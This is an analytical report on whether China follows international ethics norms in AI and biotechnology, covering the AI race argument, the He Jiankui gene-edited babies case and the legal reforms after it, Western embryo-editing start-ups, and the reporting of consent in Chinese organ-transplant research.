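# Does China follow international ethics and safety norms in biotechnology and AI, and what does that mean for Western restraint?

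## What the norms are and what counts as following them

Norms for biotechnology and artificial intelligence are standards of conduct for people whose work could do serious harm. Some forbid a practice outright, such as making biological weapons, while others allow work under certain conditions, such as patients' informed consent. China has endorsed many of these norms. Whether Chinese officials, companies and scientists follow them matters outside China because Western opponents of restraint often make what this report calls the China argument, that the West should not hold back from a technology when China will not.

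In November 2026, the CBS television programme *60 Minutes* asked President Donald Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), but he did not want regulation to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing did have the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that in China whatever President Xi says is law, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

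In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) sets out a fuller form of the reasoning, which he often hears, in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. The second step is a claim about strategy, and it could be false even if China broke every norm it signed. The third is a forecast, and people who make it usually rely on China's record.

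Trump's factual premise is wrong as he stated it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, points out that since 2023 China has had binding rules for generative AI products offered to the public. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), she also describes a more careful version of the argument, which accepts that the rules exist but holds that they protect only the Communist Party. She often hears this version from Western commentators and thinks it serves as a pretext for blocking new safeguards in the United States. She grants that Party control and censorship are central to the Chinese rules, but she cites a September 2026 risk report, linked to China's internet regulator, that covers attacks on power and transport systems and the loss of human control over a superintelligent AI. Once both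 sides concede this much, the remaining dispute is over what a given norm requires, whom in China it applies to, and whether anyone enforces it.

### Five kinds of norm

A norm can be a treaty, soft law, a professional guideline, a company pledge or a national law, and its form largely determines what happens to those who break it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which China joined in 1984, legally binds its members not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto there, so they run little risk of a formal finding against them.

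Soft law consists of international texts that states endorse without being legally bound by them. China and the other member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted one such text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in 2021. They report to UNESCO on what they have done to implement it. A government that ignores it can expect criticism but no penalty.

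Professional guidelines apply to individuals rather than states. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, first issued the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. It requires medical researchers to obtain informed consent and to get approval from an ethics review committee before starting a project. The association cannot punish anyone, but a breach can have more serious consequences for a researcher than a breach of soft law has for a state, because a journal may refuse or retract the paper and an employer or licensing board may take action.

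Companies also make their own pledges, such as the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Nobody has the authority to rule that a company has broken such a promise. The usual consequence is a damaged reputation, although in the United States the consumer regulator can treat a false public promise as deception.

Authorities can most readily stop the conduct itself through national law. The research group China Media Project explains that developers in China must file an AI model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they can legally launch it. The regulator can keep a model off the market if it fails its standards. International norms therefore often need a domestic law behind them before they change what laboratories and companies do.

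However, the same term may mean something different in Chinese domestic law, so its use is poor evidence of a shared norm. China's March 2025 standards for AI "safety" list 31 main risks. Some match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that had signed a safety pledge the previous December contributed to those standards, and China Media Project infers that they probably understand the pledge in the same way, with political security first. That inference is plausible but not secure, since a company can help draft a censorship rule and still mean what it promised about catastrophic risk.

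### Four questions about following a norm

Whether China follows a norm involves four questions: whether China endorsed it, whether China wrote it into domestic rules, whether the authorities enforce those rules, and whether conduct matches the norm. Only the last concerns compliance, and a yes to any of the others is not enough to establish it.

Animal experiments are one example. Jia (2020), in *Research ethics*, published a round table of Chinese scientists and ethicists, including Qiang Sun, who led a monkey-cloning programme in Shanghai. Sun's institute accepted the international "3R" principles: replace animals where possible, use fewer of them, and refine procedures to reduce suffering. A national policy framework existed, most research institutions had animal welfare committees, and many funding agencies required an ethics review with each grant application. But Sun said that the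 reviews were easy to pass, that some committees were not qualified to carry them out, and that some institutions may not have applied them strictly.

The norm was endorsed and backed by domestic rules, but enforcement was weak and conduct uneven. Reading only the policy framework would therefore overstate China's compliance, and visiting only the worst committee would understate it. Sun gave an insider's impression without counts, so his account shows that policy and practice can differ, but not how often they do. Renzong Qiu, a bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described the same gap in research on people. He said the health ministry had detailed rules on ethics review but did not enforce them effectively, and some researchers avoided the rules because their own interests were at stake.

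Companies can also change their conduct before regulators force them to. When China introduced a regulation on companion chatbots in 2026, some companies tried to apply the requirements as strictly as possible and removed their AI agents from app stores altogether, according to Samm Sacks.

The four questions differ in how easily an outsider can answer them. Endorsements and the texts of laws are public. Outsiders can check enforcement through fines, withdrawn licences and court judgments, if the authorities publish them. Conduct inside a hospital or a military laboratory is the hardest to see, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from published papers, leaks and scandals. Optimists about China therefore tend to cite signatures and statutes, and pessimists cite scandals. A scandal proves that enforcement failed once, but estimating the failure rate also requires knowing how many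 projects went ahead properly.

### Who "China" is

In these disputes "China" can mean the central government and the Party leadership that directs it, a ministry, a provincial or city authority, a company, a hospital, a single scientist or the military. Trump's reply to Douthat treats them as one actor, but in Jia's round table of ethicists, Xiaomei Zhai of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences blamed violations partly on divided authority. The ministries of science, education and health each ran their own rules, which left gaps. Hospital ethics committees had the sole power to approve research, and their competence varied. The planned remedy was to send riskier projects to provincial, municipal or ministerial committees. Qiu added that military hospitals needed better supervision.

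In AI it is even harder to tell who speaks for the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, is a network of existing universities and institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and an ambiguous relationship with the government, although an official of the state planning commission had confirmed government backing. The association's statements are therefore some evidence of what the leadership will tolerate, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese AI companies will do.

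One actor's breach of a norm is evidence about another actor's conduct only to the extent that the same cause affects both. If a hospital committee approves a bad protocol because nobody on it understands the science, similar failures at other hospitals are more likely, but the approval is almost no help in judging whether the army keeps to a weapons treaty. If a ministry had ordered the breach, or had known about it and ignored it, the breach would be evidence about a wider range of actors.

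There is a serious case that lax enforcement in different fields has a common cause. Qiu and the philosopher of science Weiwen Duan both told Jia's round table that some policymakers saw looser ethical oversight as a way to speed up Chinese science, and Duan said that some scientists thought so too. If that attitude were widespread, lax enforcement in one field would be a reason to expect it in others. But they named no one and gave no figures, and they were speaking in or before 2020, when the government was already planning stricter review. Their remarks are a reason to look for a common cause, but conclusions about each field still need evidence from that field.

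### Comparing China with the West

Chinese conduct should be compared with Western conduct under the same norm, using evidence of the same quality for both. Without the Western comparison, ordinary non-compliance looks like a Chinese trait. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but also that compliance was patchy worldwide. The Chinese record was still worse by that account, though by less than the first finding alone suggests. Endorsement of norms should be compared in the same way. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when its members adopted the recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

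Secrecy makes the comparison uneven. Courts, legislatures and a free press expose many Western breaches, whereas Duan said that Chinese policymakers did not want ethics problems to grow into scandals and may have discouraged public discussion of them. A short list of known Chinese breaches may therefore mean either that few occurred or that others were hidden. Where nobody can tell which, compliance should be recorded as unknown.

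### Unilateral, conditional and coordinated restraint

What Chinese conduct implies for the West depends on the kind of restraint. Unilateral restraint means holding back regardless of what others do, and much of medical ethics works this way. A doctor in London asks for a patient's consent whatever doctors in Shenzhen do, because the rule protects her patient. Some people defend unilateral restraint for AI too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers gain so much by following American ones that a US slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many assume, and that the United States could regulate without an agreement with Beijing.

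Conditional restraint means holding back only if named others do the same. The China argument seems to leave this position open, because someone who objects only that China will not stop ought to drop the objection if China does. Not everyone who uses the argument would do so. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that before his September 2026 summit with Xi, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Trump added that this was also China's position. That reads like a preference for no restraint on either side.

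Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in a passage quoted by the researcher Zilan Qian that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead American companies have over China. On this view, democracies can slow down by that much whatever China does, but slowing down further would depend on China's conduct.

Under coordinated restraint, the parties agree in advance to hold back together, usually with some way for each to verify that the others are complying. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Amodei's plan, which begins with outside evaluators inside companies, moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries and ends with global coordination. The September summit produced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Lee, but neither government agreed to slow anything down.

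### Actual and perceived compliance

Governments act on what they believe a rival will do, and that belief can be wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing against a restrained rival at 2, mutual racing at 1, and restraint against a racing rival at 0. If it believes the rival will hold back with probability p, the expected value of restraint is 3p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so restraint is better only when p exceeds one half. A government that puts p at 0.4 will race, even if the true figure is 0.9. The rival then sees it racing and lowers its own estimate, so a mistaken belief can become true. This result depends on the government preferring mutual restraint to racing against a restrained rival. If it valued the latter at 4, it would race at every value of p, and better information about China would not change its decision.

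Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives reason to think that perception drives American policy. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people kept describing China as catching up or about to win. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. Conversations on one trip are thin evidence, and they concern China's capabilities more than its compliance. But the habit Qian describes, of seizing on facts that confirm a fear, would distort judgements of compliance just as easily. In Jia's round table, Zhai made the related complaint that foreign pressure over Chinese research ethics often began with inaccurate press reports.

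Observers can also overestimate how far China agrees with international norms. China Media Project warns that Western researchers who took the Chinese companies' December 2024 pledge as a sign of agreement on AI safety overlooked how far Chinese regulators use "safety" to mean political control. If a government restrained itself because of this misreading, its condition for doing so would have been met in wording but not in substance.

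Chinese observers judge Western promises with the same suspicion. When Amodei and other American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported for the state-run *Global Times* that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. The newspaper chose these experts, so their views may not represent Chinese opinion more broadly. But an official in Beijing who believed them would see no Western restraint to match, and could argue against slowing down on the grounds that America will not stop, just as Americans argue about China.

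## Gene-edited embryos: the He Jiankui case and the rules that followed

### The 2015 experiment

In 2015 Huang Junjiu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou became the first scientists to report editing the DNA of human embryos. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) recounts that the team used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, on 86 embryos. They targeted the gene behind beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Hospitals had already discarded the embryos, none of which could have developed into a child.

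The experiment was laboratory research because nobody tried to start a pregnancy. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to descendants. Most Western scientists still disapproved. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes how *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper before the journal *Protein & Cell* published it. Jennifer Doudna, who later won a Nobel Prize for her work on CRISPR, argued that editing human embryos would do more harm than good, and the *New York Times* wrote of an ethical divide between China and the West. George Daley, a stem cell biologist at Harvard, defended Huang by pointing out that he had followed the usual rule against studying embryos beyond 14 days. The bioethicist Renzong Qiu also defended him, arguing that laboratory editing should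 be allowed and only heritable editing and genetic enhancement forbidden.

Huang's experiment broke no settled norm, but it led to one. Chinese guidelines of 2003 allowed embryo research up to 14 days, and American law leaves privately funded scientists free to do similar work in most states. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) links the experiment to a call by scientists for a moratorium and to the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing, held in Washington in December 2015. Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the organising committee with members of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society. The committee accepted laboratory work on embryos under proper oversight but rejected heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

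Western scientists have since become more open to the kind of research that Huang did. Within five years of his experiment, scientists had published more than ten papers on it. Zou and colleagues overstate the change, however, when they conclude that the controversy is over in many countries. When researchers edited single-cell human embryos in 2026, other scientists feared that the work would encourage much more of the same, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Still, the 2015 experiment is poor evidence that Chinese scientists ignore norms, because Western scientists had not yet agreed on what the norm should be.

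### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui (He is his surname) was a researcher and biotechnology entrepreneur at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He wanted to create children resistant to HIV from birth. He hoped to do this by deleting a particular stretch of 32 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells.

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The medical case for the edit was weak, because clinics can already protect the child by washing the father's sperm before in vitro fertilisation. His own team washed the sperm, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all*. The edit could add protection against infection later in life, which Braun and Meacham place in a grey zone between treatment and enhancement.

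Investigators from Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen later found that He had begun secretly assembling a team in June 2016 and had recruited eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. He found the couples through a volunteer group for people with HIV. Chinese regulations barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place.

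The consent form described the project as "AIDS Vaccine Research". According to Chen and colleagues, He did not tell the couples that safer methods could prevent transmission. The form mentioned that the editing tool might miss its target but did not explain what that could do to a child. He also hid his stakes in genetic testing companies from the couples. In The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, the sociologist Joy Zhang and the bioethicist Ruipeng Lei compare the form to a business contract, designed to protect the researchers from legal claims.

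The project had no genuine ethics approval. Investigators concluded that He had forged the review papers, which makes the hospitals and the university look like victims of fraud. But Zou and colleagues write that the institutional ethics committee did not follow the regulations, which would make the institutions partly responsible. The official account deserves some caution because it came from local authorities that had their own reasons to blame one man. Shenzhen's science and technology commission had helped fund the academic setting where he worked.

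Zhang and Lei note that He Jiankui got past four institutions and filed a record of his research in a Chinese database, where no authority reviewed it. He registered the trial on 8 November 2018, less than three weeks before he announced the births, so even a prompt review would have come too late to stop the twins' pregnancy.

On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui announced on YouTube that twin girls had been born from edited embryos. Days later, at the second international summit in Hong Kong, he revealed that another woman was in early pregnancy, and she later gave birth to a third gene-edited child. His own data suggested that the experiment had failed. Neither twin had the deletion he wanted, and the procedure had caused unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

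The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated the work on its website as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the item as criticism spread. In an open statement, 122 Chinese scientists condemned the work and called it "extremely unfair" to honest colleagues. China's vice-minister for science and technology called it "shocking and unacceptable". In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two associates of illegal medical practice. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and gave the other two lighter sentences.

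Some foreign scientists knew about He's plan beforehand. Chen and colleagues write that he told many of his scientific peers about it, including members of the international research community, and the Chinese investigators found that his team included foreign personnel. In a reader's comment on Zhang and Lei's essay, Qiu alleges that Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate, took part in the trial and in obtaining consent. Qiu presents the case as partly one of "ethics dumping", in which researchers move a study to a country with weaker oversight because their own country would not allow it. No court has ruled on Qiu's allegation. But foreign colleagues did know about the plan, so Chinese institutions were not the only ones that failed to stop He.

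### Whether Chinese law prohibited it

He Jiankui broke norms that apply to all medical research, including those in the Declaration of Helsinki. His participants did not give properly informed consent, no committee gave genuine approval, and he exposed children to serious risks for little medical benefit. He also broke the narrower norm against heritable editing, which Chinese ministries had adopted twelve years before the Washington summit. Their 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cell research ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo.

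The vice-minister was partly right to say that He had blatantly violated China's laws and regulations. He had forged review papers and evaded the rules on assisted reproduction, but the 2003 guidelines were not legally binding, and Chen and colleagues find that China had no explicit and binding rules on altering the human genome. Breaching the guidelines carried no specific criminal charge, so prosecutors relied on Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which covers people who practise medicine without a licence. The court stressed that the defendants lacked the necessary qualification, so it is unclear what prosecutors could have done about a licensed fertility doctor who had performed the same procedure.

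China had therefore endorsed the norm without making it properly enforceable. It is less clear whether the government also encouraged the breach. Chen and colleagues argue that He Jiankui was partly a product of national policy. The central government had selected him for its Thousand Talents programme, public money had supported his companies, and state television had profiled him in 2017 for a gene-sequencing machine that supposedly outperformed Western ones. He liked to speak of "world firsts", and Chen and colleagues think a permissive climate rewarded such ambitions.

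This account of his motives is plausible, but it does not explain why he is the only one known to have gone so far. Thousands of Chinese biologists worked under the same incentives, and 122 of them publicly objected within days. The government also imprisoned him, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted edited babies. The evidence supports careless promotion and weak supervision better than state approval.

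### Five rules after 2018

China's legislature first addressed the gap through the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020 and in force from January 2021. A new article governs medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos, whoever carries it out. Zou and colleagues read the Code together with the later criminal amendment as a ban on implanting edited embryos. Violating the Code itself can lead to civil liability but not imprisonment. They also criticize Chinese legislation in general for often failing to distinguish laboratory research from clinical trials, or heritable editing from editing that affects only the patient, and that criticism applies here too.

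Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, which took effect in March 2021, closed the largest gap by making it an offence to implant gene-edited or cloned embryos. Prosecutors no longer have to rely on the lack of a medical licence. The offence carries up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven years in especially serious ones, along with a fine. It begins at implantation, so editing embryos in the laboratory remains legal. *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) argues that investigators will find it hard to gather evidence about specialised experiments, that responsibility is spread over several departments, and that the criminal law is poorly connected to ethics review, which ought to catch a project before anyone commits a crime.

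In February 2023, four government bodies, including the health, education and science ministries, tried to strengthen that earlier check with new measures on ethics review. The 2016 measures had applied only to medical institutions. The new ones also cover universities and research institutes, and studies of fertilised eggs, embryos and fetuses, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s new bioethics guideline ‘most comprehensive’ since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal*. They set out administrative penalties, including for researchers who fabricate an approval or use one hospital's approval at another, and specify what a consent form must contain.

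Zhang and Lei call the measures perhaps China's most important legislation on bioethics since 2018. Lei advised on the draft, which gives their criticisms more weight. They object that the measures do not directly address privately funded research, although He Jiankui was an entrepreneur with private investors. Researchers must also record their projects in a national database, but recording a project does not require anyone to review and approve it, the same gap that He's project had passed through.

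In July 2024 a subcommittee of the national science ethics committee, which also advises on artificial intelligence, issued a guideline for research on human genome editing. Wei (2024) reports in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* that it forbids all clinical research on heritable editing and any use of edited embryos for reproduction. The guideline is addressed to researchers and their institutions. Because it is an ethics guideline, any penalties for violating it come from other rules.

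The ban is also provisional. The committee would allow clinical research to be considered once the risks and alternatives are well understood, the safety problems are solved and there is broad social consensus. Zou and colleagues see this as a shift towards a more supportive attitude to innovation, whereas Wei's headline describes a crackdown. Both readings fit the text. But the conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 summit, so they are not a sign that China is leaving the international consensus. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's professional body, similarly reclassified heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

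The most detailed rule is Order 818, the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which covers new biomedical technologies. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. Article 8 defines clinical research to include any work on human germ cells or embryos that researchers then implant. Article 9 forbids any organisation or individual to do clinical research that is prohibited by "relevant provisions issued by the state" or that raises "significant ethical issues". The first of these grounds may give legal force to guidelines that had none of their own, although the courts have yet to settle this.

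The penalties would be serious for a hospital. If it earned less than 1 million yuan from the prohibited work, the fine is 1 million to 10 million yuan. If it earned more, the fine is 10 to 20 times that amount. The hospital also loses the right to do such research for five years and may lose its licence. The people responsible face fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, much less than the court fined He, and a ban from such research lasting from ten years to life. Anyone whose conduct amounts to a crime can still be prosecuted.

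Order 818 also makes He's route harder to repeat. Only top-tier hospitals may carry out clinical research on new biomedical technologies, and a senior licensed physician must lead it. The hospital must file the project with the national health department within five working days of ethics approval. The department must then publish basic information about the project, arrange an expert evaluation, and stop the research if the evaluators find major ethical risks. This partly answers Zhang and Lei's objection to records that nobody reads. But the hospital may begin once its own committees approve, so a project could start before any outside expert has examined it.

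No detailed criticism of the Order on heritable editing has emerged, but its text leaves two further problems. It does not define "significant ethical issues", which gives officials wide discretion. Also, bodies under the Central Military Commission, not the health ministry, supervise military hospitals. The rules there are supposed to be similar, but outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the hospitals follow them.

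*Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) describes He Jiankui as still the only researcher known to have edited human embryos for implantation. The rules may be working, or a repeat may have stayed hidden. The death McCarthy reports is a reason not to be too confident that the rules are working. A girl died in a Shanghai gene-editing trial that did not involve embryos, and neither the doctors nor their institutions made her death public. Joy Zhang considers that case more worrying than He's because established scientists at a prestigious university were responsible.

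It is also unclear how firmly Chinese scholars support the wider norm against genetic enhancement. Chen and Zhang examined 76 Chinese articles on the ethics of gene enhancement and found that only about 22 per cent objected to enhancement for nonmedical purposes. Scholars who write about enhancement may be unusually interested in it, and the articles were not only about heritable changes, so the finding is weak evidence of whether scholars would support another experiment like He's. A 2019 survey by researchers at Sun Yat-sen University found the wider public more cautious. More than 60 per cent supported gene editing as a treatment for adults and children, but nearly 70 per cent did not support nonmedical uses such as raising IQ.

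### American and British law

No country allows heritable genome editing. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 96 countries, which found that 70, including China and the United States, had clear policies against it. Governments differ mainly in how they enforce the ban.

In Britain, a single regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, oversees embryo research under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, amended in 2008. Scientists need a licence from it before they start, and they can study embryos only up to 14 days old. It has not approved any clinical use of edited embryos. In China, three agencies share the responsibility, and Zou and colleagues warn that each can leave a problem to the others.

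The United States controls heritable editing mainly through funding rules and medical approval. Congress bars federal funds for research that creates or destroys embryos, but private funding is allowed. A clinical trial would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Congress has long prohibited the agency from considering experiments with gene-edited embryos. A company therefore cannot legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it can do much of the preparatory research. On paper, China is now at least as strict as the United States, because its law has made implanting edited embryos a specific crime since 2021, while the American ban depends on a restriction on the FDA that Congress could lift. Britain's system still looks stronger than China's because its regulator intervenes earlier.

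### He since his release

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon began promoting a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The therapy would not have involved embryos, but he was recruiting patients while refusing to discuss his earlier work. In February 2023 Zhang and Lei held a public meeting at which he declined to answer audience questions. Chinese media then challenged his plans, and he stopped marketing them to patients online. In March more than 200 Chinese scientists, lawyers, bioethicists and patient representatives met online to discuss the regulation of genome editing, and the speakers issued a statement condemning his research as irresponsible.

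By January 2026, He Jiankui was speaking much more freely. Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni* ("The Chinese 'Doctor Frankenstein' believes people are now ready") relays a *New York Times* interview in which he said he had resumed gene-editing research in a Beijing laboratory. He was working on Alzheimer's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and said he experimented only on mice. He lived in a state-backed research centre north of the city, in an apartment paid for by a sponsor he would not name. He also claimed that a government-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had offered him a job.

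The authorities have taken He Jiankui's passport but have not silenced him. Benjamin Hurlbut, an Arizona State University scholar who has known him for years, finds this unusual in a country so practised at censorship and thinks China now sees him as a potential asset. This is an informed guess, since officials have not explained their policy and much of what is known about He Jiankui's work comes from him. If his account is accurate, his research on mice breaks no norm against heritable editing. A senior position at a state academy would be more significant, because it would suggest that officials regard his conviction as a minor obstacle.

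He Jiankui shows no remorse and says he was ahead of his time. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, he cites China's recent regulations on new biomedical technologies as a sign that the country is ready for his ideas. Yet under Order 818, repeating his experiment would expose him to a lifetime research ban as well as prosecution. By September 2026, he had come up again only in questions about an American embryo-editing company whose founder had once been personally involved with him. She said he had no role in the company.

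### What the West did

Western scientists mostly responded to He by asking for more restraint. In 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, but supported laboratory research and treatments that do not affect descendants.

The scientific establishment was less united about the longer term. Even as they condemned He, the organisers of the 2018 Hong Kong summit wrote that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In 2020 an international commission convened by American and British academies recommended how such trials might eventually be supervised. Braun and Meacham argue that the change began before He's announcement, when a 2017 report by the American academies moved from forbidding heritable editing until certain criteria were met to permitting it if they were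 met. If they are right, the Chinese breach did not start the weakening of the norm in the West.

In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium. American investors were already funding companies that hoped to commercialise embryo editing. According to an October 2026 *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news portal Ifeng, the San Francisco start-up Preventive raised nearly $30 million. Its backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband, as well as Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for diseases and for traits such as IQ, is funding embryo-editing research at Columbia University and hopes to sell the technology eventually.

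Two other American start-ups have closed, Bootstrap Bio because it ran out of money and Manhattan Genomics because its founders fell out. One of those founders, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says her company tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. She wants to gather enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to lift the restriction on the FDA.

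This is not equivalent to what He did. Laboratory research with private money is legal in much of the United States, and none of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy. One company, Preventive, has promised not to sacrifice safety for speed. But some of the companies' plans could weaken the norm. Bootstrap Bio's founder, Chase Denecke, expected the first customers to be couples who travelled to countries with looser regulation of fertility clinics. R. Alta Charo, an American bioethicist, fears this kind of "genome-editing tourism". If an American company arranged a pregnancy with an edited embryo abroad, it would be an American example of the ethics dumping that critics described in China.

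Tie argues that it would be unethical not to pursue a safe technology that could spare people inherited diseases. The companies also claim that editing an embryo might eventually cost about $5,000, whereas existing gene therapies can cost $2 million or more per patient. Some supporters want to go beyond preventing disease. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, California, where participants discussed engineering smarter and stronger children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspects that the companies' real aim is to improve babies. Tie denies this.

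This coverage does not report the founders or backers citing China as a reason to proceed. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) ("The age of à la carte babies is coming") says Tie chose the name Manhattan Genomics because she expected gene editing to have a technological and social impact comparable to that of the Manhattan Project. The name might also suggest an arms race, since the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. He Jiankui does talk about national competition. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times quotes his prediction that Chinese gene editing will dominate the world as Chinese electric cars have.

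Founders may make the China argument to investors in private, even though it does not appear in press reports. But the companies' reported difficulties have little to do with Chinese competition. Denecke could not find enough investors who understood the technology, and the venture capital firm LongGame Ventures stayed away because of the ethical problems. The norm against heritable editing has therefore continued to restrain some Western investors, even though a Chinese scientist broke it in 2018.

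## Research published without evidence of consent: organ transplants and minority DNA

He Jiankui's experiment caused a scandal as soon as it became public in November 2018. Outsiders learned of two larger consent problems in China more slowly, by checking papers by Chinese doctors and geneticists for evidence that the people whose organs or blood were used had agreed. Most of the organs came from executed prisoners. Some of the blood came from Uyghurs and Tibetans, in studies that police officers co-wrote.

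Hundreds of papers can show how often authors reported consent, which a single scandal cannot, though consent may have been obtained more or less often than it was reported.

### Executed prisoners and the reform of 2015

The World Medical Association holds that prisoners are not in a position to consent freely. Under its current resolution, WMA (2024), doctors must never use an executed prisoner as an organ donor, even one who seems willing, because no safeguard could rule out coercion in every case. A prisoner who dies of natural causes may donate if checks confirm that he wanted to and was not coerced. Surgeons everywhere are also supposed to follow the dead donor rule, which forbids starting to remove vital organs before the donor is dead or causing the death by removing them.

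China built its transplant system largely on prisoners' organs. In 1984 six national bodies, including the supreme court and the police ministry, issued rules on using the organs of executed criminals. In 2001 a surgeon who had left China told the US Congress about taking skin from executed prisoners, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called his testimony "sensational lies", according to *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* (Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, 2019). Officials first admitted in late 2005 that hospitals used executed prisoners' organs. Surgeons performed about 120,000 transplants between 1977 and 2009, but officials counted only 130 voluntary donors by 2009.

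The Chinese Medical Association accepted the international rule in 2007, when nearly all organs still came from prisoners. The government began a pilot scheme for voluntary donation in 2010 and in 2013 required organs to be allocated through a national computer system. In December 2014 Huang Jiefu, a former vice-minister of health who led the reform, announced that from 1 January 2015 hospitals would use only organs that citizens had donated voluntarily.

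Within weeks Huang told Chinese media that death-row prisoners were citizens too and could still donate through the new system. Foreign critics saw a loophole. *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* cites a German journalist who called it an "open back door". In November 2015 Huang told the *New York Times* that he had spoken only "philosophically" and that hospitals could not do this in practice.

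### What the transplant papers reported

*Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (Rogers, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed English-language papers, published between January 2000 and April 2017, about people who had received a heart, liver or lung transplant in mainland China. The team searched three medical databases and found 445 studies covering 85,477 transplants. International standards bar journals from publishing research that uses material from executed prisoners, lacks ethics committee approval or lacks the donors' consent. The team checked each study for all three problems.

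Of the papers, 412 (92.5 per cent) did not state whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 (99 per cent) did not report that the donors had consented. Ethics approval was much more common, at 73 per cent. A committee can approve a study of the patients who received organs without asking where the organs came from, which could help explain the difference.

Some authors denied using prisoners' organs, but 19 of their papers covered 2,688 transplants carried out before 2010, when China had no voluntary donation programme. If each of the 130 voluntary donors known by then had given three organs, they would have supplied about 390. Living relatives who gave part of a liver might account for some of the rest, but it is hard to see how all 19 denials could be true.

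### The official donation figures

It is harder to tell whether China stopped using prisoners' organs after 2015. The government's main evidence that it did is its count of voluntary donors. According to figures Huang presented at the Vatican in 2017, the number of deceased donors rose from 34 in 2010 to 4,080 in 2016. Robertson and colleagues tested whether such numbers were likely to have come from real hospitals.

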